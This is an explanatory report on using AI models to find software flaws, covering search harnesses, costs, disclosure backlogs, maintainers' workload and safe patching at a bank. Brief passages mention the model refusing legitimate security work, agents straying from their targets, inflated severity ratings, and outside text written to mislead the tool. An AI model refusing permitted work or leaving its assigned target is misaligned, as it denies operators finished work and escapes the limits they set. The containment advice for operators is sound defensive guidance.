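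A tool that searches for flaws is an attractive target because it can read valuable code and lists ways to attack that code. It may also read code and documents from outside the organisation, which can contain text written to mislead it. The operator should give the tool its own account instead of an employee's, let it read only the code for the current job and keep passwords and keys out of its reach. It should not be able to change live systems or install software on employees' computers. These restrictions make the tool less convenient, since a person has to approve and apply its fixes, but they limit the damage if somebody takes it over.

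### A checklist for operators

A small operator that cannot do everything at once should start by running the tool in a sandbox and giving it its own account, because these measures limit the damage even when nobody is monitoring it.

| Action | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| Require hardware keys, and close contractors' accounts when their work ends | Outsiders use the model |
| Give the AI tool its own account, with read access to the current job's code only | Outsiders take over the tool |
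| Compare logins and bills with the team's actual work every week | Outsiders use the model |
| Keep a list of permitted targets, and require a second person's approval for exploits | Approved users misuse the model |
| Encrypt findings, store exploits separately and delete them after confirming the fix | Thieves steal the findings |
| Run the agent on a copy, and check before each run that it cannot reach the internet or the live network | The agent leaves its target |
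| Name the permitted targets in the prompt, set a time limit and accept "nothing found" as a result | The agent leaves its target |
| Monitor network traffic during the run, and name a person who can stop it | The agent leaves its target |

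## Searching an operator's software for flaws

An operator with access could give a coding assistant a program's source code and ask it to find flaws, but two security companies in Glasswing tried and abandoned this method, according to Tenable's *30 days with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) and Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026). A coding assistant follows one idea at a time, and a model can only hold a limited amount of text at once. Cloudflare estimated that one session on a program of 100,000 lines usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of what an attacker could target. At that rate, covering everything once would take about 1,000 sessions, even if none overlapped.

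Both companies therefore built a harness that splits the search into many small jobs. Other partners' harnesses differ in detail but follow much the same order.

### Choosing the systems and getting the code

A mid-sized bank planning its first search should start with the code its own staff wrote, because it can fix that code, and with the open-source components built into it. Tenable suggests choosing a service that the company's best engineer knows thoroughly, because that person can quickly tell whether the results make sense. It advises against starting with every system at once or with the most critical one. The bank might start with the service that sends customers their statements and leave payments for later.

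A model searching source code can read the programmers' comments and their names for variables and functions, and trace data from one part of the program to another. Much of this information is missing from compiled software. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* calls source code the defender's main advantage over an outside attacker, so anyone who steals it gains a lot. A bank may have only the compiled version of a supplier's product. It can search that version if its licence allows, but it will often learn more by asking the supplier to search the source code.

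The bank should also choose one exact version of the code and search only that version. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a flaw disappeared because someone repaired it or because the code changed for another reason.

### Building a test copy

An agent can search by reading code alone, which is easy to set up but leaves many suspected flaws unconfirmed. If it also has a running copy of the system, it can test them. Yan (2026), a member of Anthropic's technical staff who had worked with dozens of organisations, said in the talk *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code* that one team considered such test systems the biggest help.

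The bank should keep the copy in a closed sandbox and run the same software versions on it as in the live service. If the versions differ, the agent may report a flaw in an old component that the bank has already replaced. In Yan's example, the application and its database run inside the test environment, while the agent stays outside and sends requests as a customer would. The bank can fill the database with invented customers.

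Testing the live service would reveal configuration mistakes that a copy might not contain, but it could also interrupt the service or destroy data, and agents sometimes stray from their targets. Live testing is better left to an authorised penetration test under close human control.

### Telling the model what matters

A threat model is a document that sets out what an attacker would want, where they could get in and what defences are already in place. For the statement service, an attacker would want customers' account data and could get in through the request for a statement. For example, they could alter the request to get another customer's statement. The document should also record facts that are not in the code, such as a firewall that filters requests before they reach the service.

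Yan suggests giving the model the documentation, the code and the repair history, and then having it interview the people who run the system. Anthropic offers Glasswing partners and other qualifying security teams a tool that drafts threat models from the code. But company documents are often out of date or contradict each other, and Google Cloud warns that a model that relies on an old diagram may wrongly conclude that a route is safe.

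Without a proper threat model, the AI model produced "confident, plausible, wrong output at machine speed", so Tenable wants the most senior engineer to write the threat model, not whoever is available. This is an early sign that the main constraint is senior engineers' time, since the people who know a bank's systems best are usually busy running them.

### Mapping the code and sending out agents

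In Cloudflare's harness, one agent first reads the code from the top down and hands each part to a helper. Together they write a guide to how the program is built, where outside data enters, and where trusted parts meet untrusted ones. The guide also supplies the first list of jobs.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method that Anthropic's researchers used. They had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes raw data from the internet gets a 5. They then started one agent per file, beginning with the highest-rated files, and gave each a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. A small team could copy this method within days.

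Cloudflare usually runs about fifty agents at once. Each looks for one type of attack in one part of the code and has a few helpers of its own. Cloudflare found that narrow instructions worked better than a general request. Yan, by contrast, often halves the length of the prompt when a stronger model arrives, and may just ask it to look for places where untrusted data reaches a trusted part. The two approaches are compatible because a prompt can tell agents where to look, so that they don't all examine the same file, without telling them exactly how to look. Detailed instructions on how to look may stop a strong model from noticing something unexpected.

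The bank also has to choose between breadth and depth, or combine them as Cisco's *An Open Specification for Agentic Security Evaluation* does. The specification, known as Foundry, is a design other companies can build from, with eight core agent roles and about 130 requirements. Some agents check every function against a list of known types of mistake, while others explore freely. When the exploring agents confirm a flaw that the list missed, someone adds a rule for it, so the next search catches similar flaws on the first pass.

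Agents also tend to return to types of attack that have already worked. Cloudflare's agents mark the areas they touched but did not examine thoroughly, and the harness assigns those areas to be searched again.

Refusals can also leave code unexamined. Mythos Preview had no added cyber safeguards when Cloudflare used it, but it still sometimes declined legitimate work. It once refused to examine a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. The bank's harness should record a refusal as unfinished work so that the report doesn't show unexamined code as clean.

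### From a suspicion to a report

An agent that suspects a flaw writes a small test to trigger it and runs the test in an isolated workspace. If nothing happens, the agent revises its idea and tries again. A second agent then tries to disprove the finding. Cloudflare gives this reviewer a different prompt and does not let it report new flaws. In Yan's version, the reviewer also starts in a fresh environment and never sees the first agent's reasoning, which might persuade it. Yan advises against making the first agent judge its own findings as it goes, because it then holds back suspicions that deserve a test. The review removes many false alarms, but people still have to check the remaining findings.

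The next step, which Cloudflare considers the most important, is to find out whether an attacker can reach the flaw from outside. Many programs at a bank may share one piece of code, and a flaw in that code is dangerous only in the programs that pass it data from outsiders. Cloudflare sends a separate agent to each program that uses the shared code. If an agent finds a route to the flaw, the harness creates new search jobs in that program. Tenable gives the example of a flaw in one service that an attacker can reach only through another service three steps away, a connection that a search of either service alone would miss.

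Finally, the harness merges findings that have the same cause and reports each one in a fixed format, so that staff can sort and count them. It also needs to save its progress during a long search, so that a failure several hours in doesn't mean starting again.

### When to stop

The same search of the same code gives different results each time. Tenable saw the number of findings and their severity ratings vary by as much as 30% between runs. It also found that each pass turned up about half as many new flaws as the one before. If that pattern holds, the share found after k passes is

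1 − (1/2)^k

or 50% after one pass, 75% after two and 87.5% after three, which is where Tenable stopped. The cost of each new flaw doubles with every pass. If a pass costs $470 and the first one finds eight flaws, those cost about $59 each. The fourth pass would find one flaw, for $470.

Tenable did not publish the counts behind this pattern. The percentages also cover only flaws that this model and harness can find, so a bank should not read 87.5% as the share of all its flaws found. Using a different model for the last pass might find more new flaws than running the same one a third time.

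Cisco's design stops a search only when the agents have covered a minimum share of the code, set by the operator, and further findings are no longer worth their cost. The minimum matters because a run of empty results may only mean that the agents have been looking in the wrong place.

### What searches have cost

| Search | Amount of searching | Model cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, by Anthropic | About 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings |
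| FFmpeg, by Anthropic | Several hundred runs | About $10,000 | Several important flaws |
| Tenable's own code | 71 runs on 37 repositories | $41,718 | No total published |

The first two figures come from Carlini and colleagues, who work for the company that sells the model. If "several dozen" means about 40, a finding in OpenBSD cost up to $500. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the flaw, a second search of the same size would have a 37% chance of missing it.

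Tenable's figure is more useful to an operator because it covers a company's own services. A repository is a store of code, usually for one program or service. The average run cost $588, about 30 times as much as a run on OpenBSD, but the two costs are not comparable because each of Anthropic's runs used one agent focused on one file, while Tenable's used a whole harness.

Tenable's bill covers one engineer's work in June 2026, at the list price of Mythos 5. About 77% of the 10.1 billion tokens were text the model had already processed, which was billed at a tenth of the normal price. But storing that text for reuse cost 25% more than the normal price and made up 60% of the bill. A harness that lets its agents accumulate files and test results will therefore cost much more than one that gives them only what they need.

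Prices have also fallen. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written for partners who had used up their credits. Tenable's month of runs would have cost about $104,000 at those rates. At Mythos 5.2's current starting prices, it would cost about $33,000, or $470 per run, if the charges for stored text have fallen in proportion.

### A budget for a mid-sized bank

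Suppose the bank has 150 repositories. It searches the 30 most exposed ones three times and the others once, which makes

30 × 3 + 120 × 1 = 210 runs

These cost $470 each, or about $99,000 in total. The table also includes staff costs, at an assumed $1,200 per working day. The numbers of days are also assumptions, except for the time spent running the searches, which is based on Tenable's pace of 71 runs a month.

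| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | 210 runs | $99,000 |
| Harness and test copies | 80 days | $96,000 |
| Threat models for the 30 exposed repositories | 3 days each | $108,000 |
| Running the searches | 60 days | $72,000 |
| Total | | $375,000 |

The model accounts for about a quarter of the total cost, before anyone checks or fixes the findings. This fits Tenable's experience that senior engineers' time is the tighter limit. A bank that cuts the threat models to save $108,000 will probably spend more than that on staff time chasing false leads.

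The model's cost is also the least certain. Half of Tenable's runs cost $47 or less, but the most expensive cost just over $9,000, or about $7,200 at current prices. If ten of the bank's exposed repositories were as large as the one in that run, the model's cost would triple to about $300,000. The bank should search a few repositories of different sizes before it sets the budget. It should also cap spending on each run.

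A second round would cost less because the harness and threat models would already exist. If they needed no changes, it would cost about $171,000. Tenable put the cost of using the model continuously at up to $500,000 a year per employee, but it got this figure by multiplying the cost of one month of heavy use by twelve. It recommends occasional searches, with conventional scanners for daily checks. Tenable sells such scanners, but the advice is reasonable at these prices. A service that has changed a lot should be searched first.

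### What the partners found

Anthropic reported in May that its roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, with most finding hundreds each. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. These figures all come from Anthropic, which sells the model and did not publish how much code each partner searched or who confirmed the findings.

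*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on the blog Schneier on Security, complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic withheld details because most of the flaws were still unfixed. This justifies keeping the flaws secret, but Anthropic could still say how much each partner searched and how it checked the results. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can follow only the open-source findings, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco may repair their own products without announcing it.

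According to Anthropic, Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Cloudflare says it searched more than fifty repositories but gives no bug totals. It also says that other leading models found a fair number of the same bugs when run in the same harness, so some of the 2,000 would have turned up without a restricted model, though nobody has published how many. According to Cloudflare, the other models often stopped at describing a bug, whereas Mythos Preview could combine several minor ones into a serious attack.

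Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published much more. Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mozilla's engineers had found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, according to a Mozilla statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Anthropic's claim of "over ten times more" comes from comparing these two totals, a ratio of about 12 to 1.

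Mozilla changed both the model and its search methods between the two releases. After fixing the first flaws, which Anthropic had sent it, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its existing testing system and ran many searches in parallel. It credits both better models and better methods. Its monthly total of security fixes had already risen from 20–30 in 2025 to 60–70 in February and March, before it reached 423 in April. To separate the two effects, Mozilla would have had to run both models in the same harness on the same code with the same budget.

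Mozilla also had advantages that a bank lacks. It had years of experience with automated testing, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Mozilla usually rates a flaw by the kind of crash it causes, without building an exploit, so a high rating did not mean that an attacker could take over the browser. Firefox's layers of protection stopped some attacks. In the search records, the model repeatedly tried to escape the browser's sandbox by a route that Mozilla had closed with an earlier design change.

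Chainguard, a software security company, confirmed more than a dozen flaws in one open-source project during a six-hour run with Mythos, according to The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026). Most of them would have let an attacker run code without logging in. This suggests that a good harness can help find serious flaws within a day. But Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw in curl, so a bank cannot predict its own total from any of these cases. Old code that few people have examined will probably yield the most flaws.

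Some partners also used the model for other security work. According to Anthropic, it helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

### Power, water and hospital systems

A bank can copy most of its software onto another computer, search it there for flaws and delete the copy afterwards. A water company also depends on pumps, valves, sensors and their controllers, and a copy of its software does not reproduce the physical process. Much of this equipment stays in service for decades. Some of it was designed for isolated networks and may freeze when it receives an unexpected message.

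Searching for flaws involves sending messages that can make a device freeze. Someone can simply restart a test computer in an office, but a frozen controller could leave a pump running or stop water treatment. Hospitals have a similar problem with scanners and infusion pumps, which patients may need at any hour. Hospitals also often need the maker's approval before they change a medical device.

The safest method is to let the model read the code without running anything. For tests, the operator can use a spare device disconnected from the plant, with a simulator in place of the pumps. This is slower and more expensive than copying a bank's statement service, because somebody has to buy the device and build the simulator. If a test must involve the plant, it should wait for a planned shutdown, with engineers ready to take over by hand.

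Closed code makes the search harder still. An operator usually has only the compiled software inside its equipment, and sometimes it cannot extract even that. The software may run on an unusual chip, so an AI agent cannot easily run a copy to test for suspected flaws. Makers often write such software in C or C++, which make programmers manage memory directly, and Cloudflare got more false alarms from programs in such languages.

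A product's maker has the source code, the test equipment and engineers who understand the design, and it can write the patch. Suppose 500 water plants use the same controller, and each plant's owner pays an expert $1,200 a day to search it for ten days. Together the owners would spend $6 million, largely on finding the same flaws, and would then have to wait for the maker to fix them. The maker could spend $120,000, ten times as much as any one plant, and provide one patch for all 500.

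Giving equipment makers access to the AI protects operators from flaws in the equipment itself more than giving operators access does. Anthropic's June expansion of Glasswing fits this view, since many of the new members were suppliers.

Operators can still search for flaws in how their plants' controllers are connected, who can log in remotely and what programs their own engineers have added, none of which the maker knows. These flaws are often the easiest ways in for an attacker, and the operator can fix them without waiting for anyone. A small utility is unlikely to build a harness for this, but it may get help through products it already uses. In August Anthropic said it was working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into tools that hospitals and utilities rely on.

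If the maker has gone out of business or no longer supports the equipment, a search can still show how urgent the problem is. The operator then has to isolate the equipment from other networks or replace it.

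## Checking and reporting what the model finds

After a search, somebody has to check each suspected flaw, tell the software's maintainer and wait for a fix. Anthropic publishes figures on these steps for its own search of open-source software. These figures exclude the flaws that Glasswing's members find in their own products, but in October The Hacker News reported a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws for the programme.

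### One flaw from discovery to patch

CVE-2026-5194, a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL, let attackers forge the certificates that identify genuine servers. An attacker who also redirected a bank customer's traffic could have shown them a fake bank website. Manufacturers also build wolfSSL into connected devices, cars and industrial control systems, according to The Next Web. An attacker might have been able to pose as the server that sends instructions to a factory machine.

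Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL and wrote an exploit that forged certificates. The exploit made the finding easier to check, because a reviewer could test whether wolfSSL accepted a forged certificate. Anthropic then had to report the flaw privately to wolfSSL's maintainers.

The wolfSSL maintainers patched the flaw. Its CVE record appeared on 9 April 2026 with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to VulnCheck. The security firm Calif had found eight more wolfSSL flaws with Claude, and their records appeared that day and the next. The maintainers had nine flaws to handle at about the same time.

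Anthropic now counts CVE-2026-5194 as patched. But the patch does not protect a car or a factory controller until the manufacturer builds the new version of wolfSSL into its product and the owner installs the update. One patch in Anthropic's figures can therefore represent billions of devices, many of which may still be at risk.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

By 2 November 2026, the date of its latest figures, Anthropic had 37,966 candidate findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them (17%) and confirmed 6,009 (94% of those reviewed). Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 629 (12%). The table compares these figures with the first ones Anthropic published, 164 days earlier.

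| Step | 22 May | 2 November | Average increase per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude produced a candidate | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| An outside firm reviewed it | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| The firm confirmed it | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Anthropic reported it after review | 467 | 1,862 | 9 |
| Anthropic reported it without review | 1,129 | 3,225 | 13 |
| The maintainer acknowledged the report | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
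| The maintainer patched the flaw | 97 | 629 | 3 |

Claude produces candidates more than three times as fast as the firms review them, so the number of unreviewed candidates grows by about 64 a day. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, calculated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through its backlog (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*), and the backlog has grown since then.

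Reporting, like review, is a bottleneck. The firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had reported after review. Some of these were probably duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says it has not had the capacity to report many others.

Patching is slower still. Maintainers had not yet patched 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. At the average pace since May, that would take

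4,458 ÷ 3.24 ≈ 1,376 days

or nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The real time could be much shorter, because patches come late. Anthropic's public ledger contained about 2,300 reported flaws in early September. More than half of the 5,087 reports were therefore probably less than 90 days old in November, and their maintainers were still within the usual disclosure period. If all 629 patches were for the older reports, maintainers had fixed about 27% of those.

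Anthropic also misses some patches, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then depends on Claude to spot the change in the code. Judging by the figures, though, reporting more flaws would mostly add to the maintainers' backlog.

### What counts as a true positive

Anthropic's true positive rate of 94% includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers cannot normally reach the affected code. The firms have good reason to count these, since they often cannot know what a maintainer will decide. But the rate is higher than the share of reports that lead to a repair, and Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure.

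The rate is also a poor guide to the 31,590 candidates that the firms have not reviewed, because the reviewed ones are not a random sample. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look critical or high in severity. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces. About 29,800 of the unreviewed candidates would be real flaws at a rate of 94%, but only about 15,800 at 50%.

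Anthropic could narrow this range by having the firms review only 400 of the unreviewed candidates, chosen at random. That would be enough to estimate the true positive rate for the whole backlog to within about five percentage points.

### Two batches of reports to curl

In its first test on curl, Mythos Preview listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent several hours reviewing them and judged only one to be a vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, although he considered AI tools in general far better than older code scanners.

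A much larger batch arrived on 5 November. Curl had joined OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic opened to open-source projects in October and that sends maintainers reports no human has checked. The first email listed 45 vulnerabilities, 44 of them rated low. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdict:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 5 |
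| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The patch suggested in the completely wrong report would have created the vulnerability it was supposed to remove.

By curl's standard, 11% of the 45 reports described vulnerabilities, but 41 (91%) described real problems in the code, which is close to Anthropic's true positive rate. Much of the disagreement over accuracy may therefore come from different thresholds for calling a bug a vulnerability. Curl had recently raised its threshold, so the 11% would have been higher a year earlier. The distinction matters to maintainers because a vulnerability needs a CVE record and an advisory, and users may have to update quickly, while an ordinary bug can wait.

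Anthropic had already used the scanner to find a far more serious flaw in curl, which its employee Luna Tong reported on 15 September. When handling some uploads, curl could keep using memory after releasing it. A malicious server could fill that memory with its own data and make curl run the attacker's code. An attack depended on so many conditions that Stenberg expected most attempts to cause only a crash. Even so, this was only the third flaw since 2021 that curl's maintainers had rated high.

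They confirmed it within hours, brought the next release forward by two weeks and published the fix on 14 October. The May scan either missed this flaw or ran before the code containing it was added. A project can therefore get a valuable report from a tool whose other reports are mostly trivial.

### How severe the flaws are

Maintainers often consider a flaw less serious than Claude does. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares their ratings of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

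The outside firms agreed with Claude much more often. Anthropic compared the two sets of ratings for 1,868 findings, and 88% matched exactly. Agreement was weakest on the findings that Claude had rated critical, where the firms confirmed only 170 of 302 (56%).

The 88% probably makes Claude look better than it is. It covers only findings in Anthropic's ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report. In May, Anthropic gave results for all 1,752 reviewed findings that the model had rated high or critical, including the false alarms. Reviewers had confirmed 62% of them as high or critical. In the November comparison, the figure was 96%. Claude may have improved, but the ledger also leaves out many findings that reviewers rejected or considered minor.

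Anthropic attributes the remaining gap to maintainers applying rules specific to their project, which Claude does not know when it assigns a rating. Maintainers may also know that nobody uses the affected feature in the dangerous way. Garrity criticised Anthropic for not publishing the details behind each score, without which outsiders cannot tell why the ratings differ. Inflated ratings can delay the most urgent repairs, because a maintainer with 40 reports marked "high" has to work out alone which to fix first.

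### VulnCheck's audits

Garrity has compared Anthropic's claims with public records since April. In September, he found that Anthropic's headline figure was 421 patched flaws, but its ledger marked only 202 as fixed. The ledger also contained 82 CVE records, while Anthropic's separate list of them had 70. He suspected that Anthropic had not reviewed the ledger carefully enough.

He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In an earlier case, AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. These cases are direct evidence that different people find the same flaws. They also show that slow reporting wastes effort, since Anthropic's reviewers spent time on flaws that had already been fixed.

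Garrity's latest audit, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is harsher. He counted 217 fixed flaws in the ledger, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates. He also counted 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the records published this year.

The figure of 15 is misleading. As Cornelißen pointed out, Anthropic's broader count was 629 patched flaws, of which the ledger marks 217 as fixed. That count had risen by 208 since Garrity's September audit. Garrity has a stronger case that the figures are hard to reconcile, because outsiders can check a patch only after Anthropic names the project in its ledger.

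Garrity also misread the duplicates, which rose from 2 to 1,670 in his count, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic marks an entry as a duplicate when it matches another of its own findings, and withdraws entries for flaws that were already known. The duplicates are therefore evidence of poor sorting at Anthropic, not of rediscovery.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, as Anthropic does. Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment by 11 November, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

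### The burden on maintainers

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic they were short of time, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly so that they could design patches. High- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of Anthropic's reports by May, but only 71% by November. Some of the later reports were too recent to have been answered, though the fall also fits with maintainers becoming more overloaded.

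Duplicate reports from Anthropic added to maintainers' work. By October it had sent them nearly 5,000 unchecked reports at their request, Poireault wrote, yet the November total was 3,225. Anthropic explained that it no longer counted many of the reports because they had turned out to duplicate its other findings.

Better models have not solved the problem for curl. Stenberg says a high volume of accurate reports is much harder to manage than the invented reports curl used to receive. He can't ignore the accurate ones, because some describe real vulnerabilities and some of curl's maintainers sell support to companies that depend on it. If curl declines to issue a CVE record for a real flaw, somebody else can issue one.

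curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. They caught up on features and documentation and took holidays, and no emergency arose. By autumn the key maintainers were overloaded again, and on 26 October curl began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public. This lets more people help assess and fix the flaws, but it also lets attackers read about them before a fix is released. Stenberg accepts that risk to keep the project going.

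Anthropic is responsible for only part of this load. Stenberg noted that if curl had not asked for the 45 reports, other people with capable models would probably have found the same problems and reported them one by one. A batch from one sender may be easier to handle if someone has removed the duplicates first.

### What makes reports easier to handle

When an expert has checked a report, the maintainer doesn't have to confirm that the problem is real. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends unchecked reports only for projects that can already keep up with checked reports of serious flaws. A volunteer who is behind on those should stay with checked reports, even though they arrive more slowly.

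Stenberg advises people who report flaws to start with a short paragraph, written by a human, that explains the problem and the harm it could do. AI-written reports are often hundreds of lines long and repetitive. The sender should include a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw, because the maintainer will need one to test the fix. AI tools are good at writing these. The sender should also work out which version introduced the flaw and ask how the project wants to receive any further findings.

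A proposed patch helps even if it is incomplete. Some of the patches in curl's November batch were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to work through a long report and write the fix themselves. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still open when Stenberg described the results.

Funders can pay for this work. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation that helps maintainers process and triage reports. Alpha-Omega also handled open-source projects' access to Mythos Preview, though not always smoothly. Stenberg signed a contract for access, waited for weeks, and then accepted an offer to have someone else run the scan.

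If an expert costs $1,200 a day and can check three findings a day, checking all 31,590 unreviewed candidates would cost about $12.6 million, or $400 each. That is affordable next to the $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic promised Glasswing's members, but maintainers would receive thousands more reports when they patch about three a day of the flaws Anthropic has found. Paying maintainers to write and test fixes would probably do more good than paying for more checks. Usage credits help less, since a model can draft a patch but somebody who knows the project still has to approve it.

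### When a company checks its own code

Companies using Anthropic's code-scanning product, which ran on the public model Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. That is about 100 a day, compared with three a day for the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects. The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not say how many companies took part or how serious the flaws were. But a company fixing its own code can avoid coordinated disclosure, have its reviewer ask the programmer who wrote the code, and order its staff to fix a flaw within the week.

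If the mid-sized bank from the previous section received 1,000 candidate findings, checking them at $400 each would cost $400,000, slightly more than the search. The bank should therefore start with the possible flaws that outsiders can reach. After confirming a flaw, the reviewer should judge the harm to the bank's own systems and name the person who will fix it. The reviewer should also check a few low-rated findings at random to see whether the model underrates some.

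Some of the flaws will be in open-source components, where the bank is in the same position as Anthropic. The bank should check whether the maintainer already knows about each flaw, then send a short, tested report with a proposed patch. A bank with its own programmers can also offer their time to the project, because many volunteers need help more than another finding.

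## Installing fixes without breaking the service

After a bank confirms a flaw, it has to change software that customers are using. The fix may add only one condition to the code, as it did in OpenBSD. But a large bank runs thousands of machines and many programs that depend on each other, so a small change to one program can stop another from working.

The number of changes has also risen. Microsoft's monthly update fixed a record of about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, had warned in July of "a big change in the amount of work" (*BofA's Moynihan Joins Bank CEOs Warning About Mythos AI Risks*, Bloomberg, 2026).

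### From a confirmed flaw to a working repair

Staff first rank the flaws by whether an outsider can reach the affected system, whether attackers already use the flaw and how much damage it could do. A moderate flaw on the customer login page may need fixing before a critical one on a test machine with no outside connection. To do this, the bank needs an accurate list of the programs and versions on each machine. If each flaw takes 15 minutes to assess, 170 flaws take about 43 hours, or roughly a week for one person. Assessing 1,400 flaws takes 350 hours, or a week for nearly nine people.

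If the code is its own, the bank then writes the patch. Otherwise, it gets the patch from the supplier. Suppliers such as Microsoft put many fixes into one update, so the bank usually can't choose among them. The number of installations therefore grows more slowly than the number of flaws, but each installation changes more code.

Testers have to check that the flaw is gone, by running the exploit or reproducer against the patched copy, and that everything else still works. The second check takes longer because they have to try ordinary transactions and every other program that relies on the changed code.

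A modest rise in volume can cause long delays here. Suppose a team can test 50 patches a week and 40 arrive at random times. In a simple queueing model, the average time from a patch's arrival to the end of its test is

1 / (50 − 40) = 0.1 weeks

or half a working day. If 48 arrive each week, the average is 1 / (50 − 48) = 0.5 weeks, five times as long. Above 50 a week the queue never clears, and the team has to test less thoroughly, get help or leave some patches for later.

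Banks usually change important systems at night or at weekends, and avoid busy days such as the end of the month. If a system has one four-hour slot a week and each installation takes an hour, staff can install four patches separately each week. If there are more than four, they have to combine patches or work while customers are using the system. When a combined installation fails, they have to find out which patch caused the problem.

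The safest way to install a patch is in stages, starting with a small share of the live machines. Staff compare error rates, response times and failed logins on those machines with those on the rest. Before patching more machines, they need to wait until the first group has handled enough traffic to reveal rare faults. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 has a 10% chance of appearing in the first 1,000 requests and a 95% chance of appearing in the first 30,000. Some faults appear only under full load or in a job that runs once a month.

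If the patch causes trouble, staff go back to the previous version. They should practise this beforehand, because some patches change how a program stores its data, and the old version may be unable to read it. Later patches may also depend on the one they want to remove. Going back restores the flaw, which attackers may know about by then, so the system needs other protection until a better patch is ready.

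Even a careful bank will have more outages when it installs more fixes. Suppose each fix independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one. With 170 fixes in a month, the chance of at least one outage is

1 − 0.999¹⁷⁰ ≈ 16%

With 1,400 fixes, the chance that at least one fails is about 75%. To bring that back to 16%, the bank would have to make each fix about an eighth as likely to fail, while its testers have less time for each one.

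### Systems that have to wait

Sometimes a bank cannot patch a system quickly because the supplier has not released a fix, the fix failed its tests, or the system is too old to change safely. The bank can then make the flaw harder for attackers to reach. For example, if only the statement service needs the archive of old statements, a firewall can block connections to the archive from every other machine. Staff can also turn off the vulnerable feature if customers can manage without it.

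A filter in front of the system can block requests that trigger the flaw. This is often quicker than a patch, but an attacker may find a way to write the request that gets past the filter, and the filter may block some legitimate customers. Operators can also restrict access by closing unused accounts, requiring a second proof of identity and cutting suppliers' remote connections when nobody needs them. Monitoring can shorten a break-in if somebody is on duty to respond, but it doesn't prevent one.

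These measures can also break things, for instance when a new firewall rule cuts a forgotten connection. Staff should test each measure, name a person responsible for it and set a date to review it. Otherwise temporary protection tends to become permanent, and after a year of heavy patching nobody may know which rules still matter. The bank should start planning to replace any system that will never get a patch.

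### Waiting a week or installing today

Suppose a supplier has just published a patch for a flaw in the bank's statement service. A break-in would cost the bank $20 million and an outage $3 million. The chance that an attacker breaks in through the flaw within a week is 0.5%. Installing the patch untested carries a 5% chance of an outage, which a week of testing would cut to 0.5%.

The bank could also install the patch on 5% of its machines today and on the rest tomorrow. Assume that the first day reveals nine out of ten faults, and that a fault on those machines costs 5% as much as a full outage. The expected losses are then:

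| Choice | From a break-in | From an outage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
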